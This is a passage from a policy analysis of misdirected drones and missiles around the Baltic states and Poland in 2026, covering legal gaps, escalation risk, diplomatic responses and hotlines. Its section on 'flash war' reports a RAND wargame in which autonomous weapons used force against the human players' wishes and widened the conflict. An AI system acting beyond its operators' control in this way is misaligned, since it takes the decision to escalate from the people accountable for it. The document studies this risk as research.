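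The group finished its work in September 2026 without restoring the requirement for predictable and reliable weapons, which American and Russian diplomats had reportedly removed. A country in Latvia's position could have cited that requirement against the owner of a weapon that mistook one country's fuel tanks for another's. The parent treaty's review conference, scheduled for November 2026, was to decide the next step. That conference also works by consensus, so any member that prefers non-binding language can block negotiations on a treaty.

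*Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a study by Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues for the UN's disarmament research institute, reports that states also disagree about whether existing law is sufficient. It warns that the opacity of AI systems may hinder investigations into alleged violations. An investigator at Rēzekne with an intact drone might be able to read its coordinates but not work out why its network had scored a particular tank as a target. The target-selection records in the US Senate committee's draft law could help explain that choice.

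International rules on radio interference are older and more specific. The regulations of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates radio frequency use, forbid false or misleading signals, which seems to cover spoofing. But the ITU's constitution lets states run their military radio installations as they choose and asks them to follow the rules on harmful interference only as far as possible.

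In March 2025 the ITU, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the International Maritime Organization expressed grave concern in a joint statement about the jamming and spoofing of satellite navigation. They urged governments to protect the signals, keep older navigation aids working as a backup, and report interference. The statement created no penalties, and none of the three bodies can make a government switch off a transmitter. A country that suffers interference normally complains first to the government responsible for the transmitter. For the Baltic states that is Russia, which denies the interference.

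## How a redirected or triggered weapon could widen a conflict

Legal complaints take months, and a government whose territory has just been hit may not want to wait. The fear is inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict widens through acts that were not meant to widen it. *Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 RAND study by Forrest Morgan and colleagues, limits the term to deliberate acts that one side does not realise the other will see as crossing a line. It calls escalation accidental when the act itself is a mistake. Jamming that sends a drone into a neighbouring country is closer to inadvertent escalation in this narrower sense, while a battery firing at a false track is an example of accidental escalation.

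The argument that misled weapons could cause a wider war has four steps:

- A weapon strikes or threatens a party that its owner did not mean to attack.
- That party cannot find out in time what went wrong.
- It responds as if someone had attacked it.
- Automated weapons shorten the time in which people could stop the exchange.

The first step has happened repeatedly in the Baltic states since March 2026. The second is also realistic. Ukraine took three days to confirm that the drones at Rēzekne were its own. When three objects came down in south-eastern Poland on 20 November, the defence minister said they were most likely two missiles and a drone. Two days later prosecutors said all three were Russian Kh-101 cruise missiles, according to Vigil Consilium's *NATO Eastern Flank weekly brief* (2026). The Polish government and the Kremlin still disagree about why they came down. Neither delay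 did much harm, because nobody was preparing to retaliate within days. There is much less evidence for the last two steps.

### What governments did in 2026

The most serious consequences of the Rēzekne strike were political. The two stray drones injured no one, but they helped to bring down the government of Latvia, a NATO member. The defence minister, Andris Sprūds, resigned on 10 May at the demand of the prime minister, Evika Siliņa, who blamed him for developing anti-drone systems too slowly. Her coalition partner then withdrew its support, and she resigned on 14 May, a few months before scheduled elections (The Irish Times' *Latvian government collapses over Russia-bound Ukrainian drones* (2026)).

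NATO aimed its military response at the drones themselves. On 19 May, a Romanian jet over Estonia fired the first missile that the alliance's Baltic air mission had used in its defence since 2004, according to Reuters' *Errant Ukrainian drones fuel tensions on NATO's eastern flank* (2026). At a summit in Ankara, NATO then delegated the authority to fire to an air operations centre in Germany, and Romanian and Italian fighters have since used it, according to Großwald's *NATO Calls the Poland and Romania Airspace Violations* (2026). This sped up the decision to fire without automating it. The jets still failed to bring down the drone that crossed Lithuania in November.

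Shooting down a Ukrainian drone over Estonia carries little risk of war with Ukraine, which apologised. Its foreign ministry offered to send experts to help establish what had happened, according to European Pravda's *Ukraine apologises over drone incidents in Estonia* (2026). Estonian officials had told Kyiv that the incursions were unhelpful and that they expected it to control its drones better.

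Russia used the incursions to accuse the Baltic states of joining the war. Re:Baltica's *How Russian propaganda created the tale of Baltic’s opening the skies* traces the accusation to a post on 26 March by Mash, a Telegram channel with more than three million followers, which claimed the three countries had officially opened their airspace to Ukrainian drones. A state television programme repeated the claim within an hour. The next day a commentator on another programme suggested shooting the drones down over the Baltics. On 6 April Russia's foreign ministry said it had warned the three governments and that "retaliatory measures" might follow. Latvia, which had already formally protested about the campaign, said it had received no such warning.

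In May Russia's ambassador to the UN said that Ukraine planned to launch drones from inside Latvia, and that Russia would fire back. On 23 November Russia's foreign ministry told an Estonian diplomat that Estonia's actions were "on the verge of triggering open war", according to The Straits Times' *Moscow accuses Estonia of hostile actions on ‘verge of triggering open war’* (2026). Airspace was one of several complaints behind that warning, but the main one was Estonia's decision to close its border with Russia after an attempted arson attack that it blames on Russian security services.

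Linas Kojala, who heads a research centre in Vilnius, told Reuters that there was a risk of unintended escalation. A Baltic security official told Reuters that Russia's rhetoric was mostly for a domestic audience and that the region's security had not changed. Russia does not appear to have carried out its threat to fire on the Baltic states over the drones, which so far supports the official's view.

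A Ukrainian drone that strays into Latvia and then recovers its course reaches Russia from NATO territory, and one of the November drones flew from Latvia towards Russia. To a Russian radar crew, such a drone could look like the kind of attack that state television had been describing, even if Russian jamming had caused the detour. There is no public evidence that a Russian commander has made this mistake. A senior Swedish military source told Reuters that Ukraine deliberately flies its drones close to the Baltic border because Russia would not want to fire into NATO territory. Ukraine denies this. If the source is right, Ukraine is relying on Russian restraint to protect its drones, and has made the Baltic states depend on it too without consulting them.

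### Meetings without Article 4

Under Article 5 of NATO's founding treaty, an armed attack on one member counts as an attack on all. Article 4 only lets a member request consultations if it believes its security is under threat. No member invoked Article 5 over the incursions. In September 2025 Poland had requested consultations under Article 4 after Russian drones entered its airspace, as NATO (2025) confirmed, and Estonia did the same that month over Russian fighter jets. Even then, Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, told parliament there was no reason to claim the country was in a state of war (Gov.pl's *Poland Moves to Invoke NATO Article 4 After Airspace Violation* (2025)).

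In 2026 the allies met without invoking Article 4. On 12 August their Council discussed airspace violations in Poland and Romania and other drone incidents, according to NATO (2026). Großwald noted that no member had requested Article 4 consultations since a Russian missile came down in Poland on 30 July. The Council held an emergency session on 23 November about the three missiles in Poland, but Vigil Consilium found no source describing it as an Article 4 consultation. Reports on the spring incursions do not seem to mention a request either.

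One explanation is that NATO's own officials discouraged requests. Anonymous sources cited in Kommersant's *Rapporteur* (2026) said the secretary general's office feared that frequent use would make the article meaningless. The newspaper also reported that Poland had planned to invoke it in November but settled for the emergency session. These accounts are second-hand, although they fit what happened.

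The three missiles spent about three minutes over Poland, and nobody fired at them because crews operating under peacetime rules could not identify them in bad weather. Poland's foreign minister, Radek Sikorski, has since argued that shooting down an approaching missile over Ukraine, at Ukraine's request, would be self-defence. ABC News' *Russian missile incident in Poland poses a new challenge to NATO* (2026) reports that NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, said on 1 December that there was "no consensus" on this. Firing earlier would give interceptors more chances to hit a real missile. But NATO forces would then regularly fire at Russian weapons over a war zone, where a crew that misidentified an aircraft might kill a Russian or Ukrainian pilot.

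### A harder case: Azerbaijan Airlines flight 8243

The Baltic governments trusted Ukraine, the stray drones injured nobody, and investigators had weeks to work. Any of these might explain why the incidents did not escalate. Flight 8243 is a harder test because it killed 38 people and the government responsible took months to admit it.

On 25 December 2024 an Embraer 190 with 67 people on board left Baku for Grozny, in southern Russia, during a period of Ukrainian drone attacks on the city. According to Azerbaijan's reading of the flight recorders, summarised in Kun.uz's *Azerbaijan responds to Kazakhstan’s report on the AZAL plane crash* (2025), the aircraft lost its GPS signal over Russian territory, including Grozny. The crew twice failed to land in bad weather and decided to return to Baku. The recorders then picked up two loud sounds from outside, within 24 seconds of each other, and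 one hydraulic system failed four seconds after the first sound. The crew reported a bird strike. The damaged aircraft crossed the Caspian Sea and crashed near Aktau, Kazakhstan.

Kazakhstan's preliminary report on the Azerbaijan Airlines crash recommended that airlines and aviation authorities assess the risks of flying where aircraft lose GPS signals. Russia's aviation agency replied that the report drew no conclusion about the cause (Meduza's *Kazakhstan releases preliminary report on Azerbaijan Airlines plane crash*, 2025). An interim report a year after the crash said that parts of a warhead had presumably caused the damage, but that it was impossible to establish where the warhead came from (OC Media's *Kazakhstan’s interim report finds ‘warhead elements’ caused Azerbaijan Airlines crash*). By March 2026 the investigators had received the manufacturers' assessments of the navigation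 equipment, and the inquiry was still open.

By then Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, had acknowledged, in October 2025, that Russian air-defence missiles had caused the damage. He had apologised three days after the crash without accepting responsibility. His later admission, like Ukraine's confirmation after Rēzekne, established more than the wreckage did.

Navigation interference and air-defence fire both endangered the airliner, but nobody has shown that the interference led the missile to it. Interference may have contributed, since the aircraft's tracking broadcasts disappeared at about the time the pilots lost GPS. A missile battery that relied on those broadcasts would have had one less way to recognise an airliner. But a battery crew that expected drones in fog might have fired anyway. There is no public evidence that the missile system was operating without human approval.

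Azerbaijan's president, Ilham Aliyev, said within days that Russia had shot the aircraft down by accident, and accused Russian officials of trying to cover it up. Relations deteriorated badly in 2025, partly because of unrelated arrests. In April 2026, the two foreign ministries announced a settlement that included compensation (Petrova, 2026, *Россия и Азербайджан договорились о компенсациях за крушение самолета AZAL*). Neither country seems to have threatened the other with force over the crash.

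### Why these incidents did not become wars

Two older incidents are useful comparisons. NATO's published list of Article 4 consultations records that Syrian shells killed five civilians in Turkey in October 2012, during Syria's civil war. Turkish artillery fired back the same day. In November 2022, a missile killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów. Early news reports blamed Russia, but by the next day Polish and NATO leaders thought it was probably a stray Ukrainian air-defence missile.

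| Incident | Deaths | Relations with the weapon's owner | Was the cause known quickly? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syrian shells in Turkey, 2012 | 5 | Hostile | The source was, the intent was not | Artillery fire the same day |
| Przewodów, 2022 | 2 | Friendly | A probable cause within a day | No use of force |
| Flight 8243, 2024 | 38 | Close but uneasy | Suspected in days, admitted after nine months | A diplomatic dispute, then compensation |
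| Rēzekne, 2026 | 0 | Friendly | The owner was, after three days | Two resignations and calls for more air defence |
| Missiles in Poland, November 2026 | 0 | Hostile | The weapon was, after two days; the intent is disputed | Protests and a surveillance aircraft |

None of the three explanations fits every case. The crash of Flight 8243 killed far more people than the Syrian shells, but only the shells led to military retaliation. Poland does not trust Russia, and Tusk called the November missiles a probable provocation, yet Poland did not respond with force. Relative strength may matter as much as trust. Turkey could shell Syria at little risk, whereas Azerbaijan and Poland were dealing with a nuclear power. Aliyev also never claimed that Russia had meant to hit the airliner, which helped avoid escalation.

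Five hand-picked cases can't separate these causes, and the long run of peaceful outcomes in the Baltic is weaker evidence than it looks. None of Estonia's 39 recorded drone entries led to fighting. If the entries were independent, the rule for weapon trials without a failure would put the upper limit on the chance of escalation per entry at about

3 ÷ 39 ≈ 8 per cent

The entries happened on only 12 days, so they were not independent, and counting days instead of entries raises the upper limit on the risk to 25 per cent. The real risk is surely much lower, but the reasons for thinking so must come from how the governments behaved, because the count alone cannot rule out a serious danger. The count also includes no case in which a drone hit a school or a crowded train.

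### Machines that answer machines

In all five incidents, people decided how to respond, but Paul Scharre and others have warned of a "flash war", in which automated weapons on two sides react to each other faster than their commanders can follow. They compare it to the American stock market on 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped to drive prices down by about 9 per cent, most of which they regained within minutes. The recovery began after one exchange's software paused trading in an important contract for five seconds, but two armies have no shared authority that can order a pause.

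Whether such an exchange of fire grows depends on how many automatic shots each shot provokes. If that number is *r* on average, then after *n* rounds the latest round contains

shots in the first round × *r*ⁿ

Suppose each round takes ten seconds and commanders need five minutes to intervene, which allows 30 rounds. By then, an exchange with *r* = 0.9 has shrunk to 4 per cent of its original size, while one with *r* = 1.2 has grown 237-fold. If commanders could intervene after one minute, the exchange with *r* = 1.2 would only have tripled.

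These numbers are invented, but they show what the disagreement is about. Air-defence systems keep *r* close to zero because they shoot at incoming objects, and an intercepted missile does not return fire. Weapons that automatically fired back at a launcher could raise *r* above one. No country is publicly known to have let a weapon retaliate across a border without a person's approval, so the warning is about a choice that governments have yet to make.

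The best-known study of the problem is a wargame described in RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues. In the game, China faced the United States and Japan in a future East Asia where autonomous weapons were widespread. Human players made each government's decisions, including how much autonomy to give its weapons, and some increased it to show resolve. When something happened that the players had not anticipated, weapons on autonomous settings used force against the players' wishes, and the conflict escalated.

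The game is useful because it shows one way this could happen. Players who raise a weapon's autonomy as a signal also give up some control over what it does next. But it was a single exploratory game, so it can't show how likely such an outcome is. The organisers had to assume how weapons that do not yet exist would behave, and players who know that nobody will die may take risks that real leaders would avoid. The game did not test spoofing or hijacking specifically, but an adversary who deceived a weapon would also cause events that its owner had not anticipated.

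The first of two main replies to the warning is that people still decide whether to retaliate after a mistaken shot. The record supports this; for example, neither the Patriot shootdowns nor Syria's false alarm led to a wider war. It is less reassuring about a future in which commanders themselves rely on software to understand what is happening.

The second reply is that losing a machine matters less than losing a crew. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Donald Trump approved retaliatory strikes but called them off, and said it would have made a big difference if someone had been on board. In Erik Lin-Greenberg's *Wargame of Drones* (2022), players responded less forcefully to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft. But governments may also be more willing to send drones into dangerous places and to shoot at them, which would produce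 more incidents. The argument also covers only the loss of the weapon. Harm to people in a block of flats matters just as much when a misled drone hits the building as when a pilot bombs it.

### Doubt as restraint and as cover

When it is unclear who redirected a weapon, a government has a reason to wait and can avoid retaliating without looking weak. Latvia could treat Rēzekne as an accident partly because nobody could prove otherwise. The uncertainty also protects an attacker. Stezhensky reports in *Kyiv apologizes as stray drones test allies’ patience and air defense systems* that the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, said in June that Moscow was using the drone incidents to deflect blame for any unintended Russian strike or a possible false-flag attack.

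Repeated incidents make this harder to manage. Suppose a government will retaliate only if it is 90 per cent sure that an incident was deliberate, and that it faces ten incidents, each of which it considers 70 per cent likely to be deliberate. It never retaliates. But if the incidents are independent, the chance that all ten were accidents is

0.3¹⁰ ≈ 0.000006

so the government can be almost certain that someone has attacked it without being able to say when. In practice, the doubts are connected, because they all depend on whether the suspected attacker has such a policy. If it doesn't, all ten may be accidents.

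Estonia's foreign minister, Margus Tsahkna, called in December for allies to draw red lines and keep to them, warning that Russia would otherwise keep pushing (ABC News' *Poland urges NATO to destroy Russian missiles, drones before they land* (2026)). A firm line would give an attacker less room to excuse a deliberate incursion as an accident, but it would also commit NATO to a response before investigators knew whether a weapon had crossed by accident. A line based on harm, or on refusal to cooperate with an inquiry, would be slower to enforce but less likely to punish a navigation error.

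### Hotlines, warnings and shared data

Most proposals for managing these incidents are ways to get an explanation to the right people sooner. Several were in use in 2026, almost entirely between Ukraine and friendly countries.

| Measure | What it could prevent | Used in 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline between a weapon's owner and nearby countries | Mistaking a stray weapon for an attack | Yes, according to Ukraine |
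| Warning that a weapon has gone astray | People having no time to take shelter | In some cases, according to Ukraine |
| Joint examination of wreckage | Blaming the wrong country | Partly; Estonia consulted Ukrainian experts about Auvere |
| Sharing of radar and radio data | Slow or mistaken identification | Partly; Latvia consulted Ukraine about a drone in November |
| Notice of jamming from the country doing it | Surprise at where weapons end up | No public sign of it |
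| Agreement on incidents involving autonomous weapons | Disputes over what a weapon's behaviour meant | No such agreement exists |

Heorhii Tykhyi, the Ukrainian foreign ministry's spokesman, described the hotlines and warnings in June but did not say when they began or how often they had worked. The public warning at Rēzekne in May came late, so either Latvia received no useful warning from Ukraine or it did not pass one on in time. An owner can warn others only if it knows that its weapon has strayed, and the operators of a long-range drone with no data link may not know.

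The Atlantic Council's *How Russia exploits drone incursions in the Baltics* (2026) recommends that the Baltic states build up electronic-warfare monitoring, low-altitude detection and ways to attribute incidents quickly, with Ukraine's help. Faster attribution would leave less time for rumours to spread. But a finding by Ukraine and its allies is unlikely to persuade Russia, which did not need gaps in the evidence to make its claims about who opened Baltic airspace.

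Communication between NATO and Russia is a bigger gap. The United States and Russia set up a line between their militaries in March 2022 to avoid clashes over Ukraine, and American officials said late that year that they had used it only once. No public evidence shows that anyone used it for the stray drones. In 2021 Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an agreement on incidents involving autonomous weapons, modelled on the 1972 agreement in which the American and Soviet navies promised to avoid dangerous manoeuvres near each other. The naval agreement worked between enemies because neither side wanted a collision. Promises about software would be harder to verify, though countries could more easily check rules on where autonomous weapons may operate.

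A more basic obstacle to advance notice of jamming is that it would reveal to Ukraine when and where Russia's defences were active. Russia could reveal less by giving its neighbours a record of its transmissions after an incident. This would help them work out why a drone had turned, but Russia would have to stop denying the interference.
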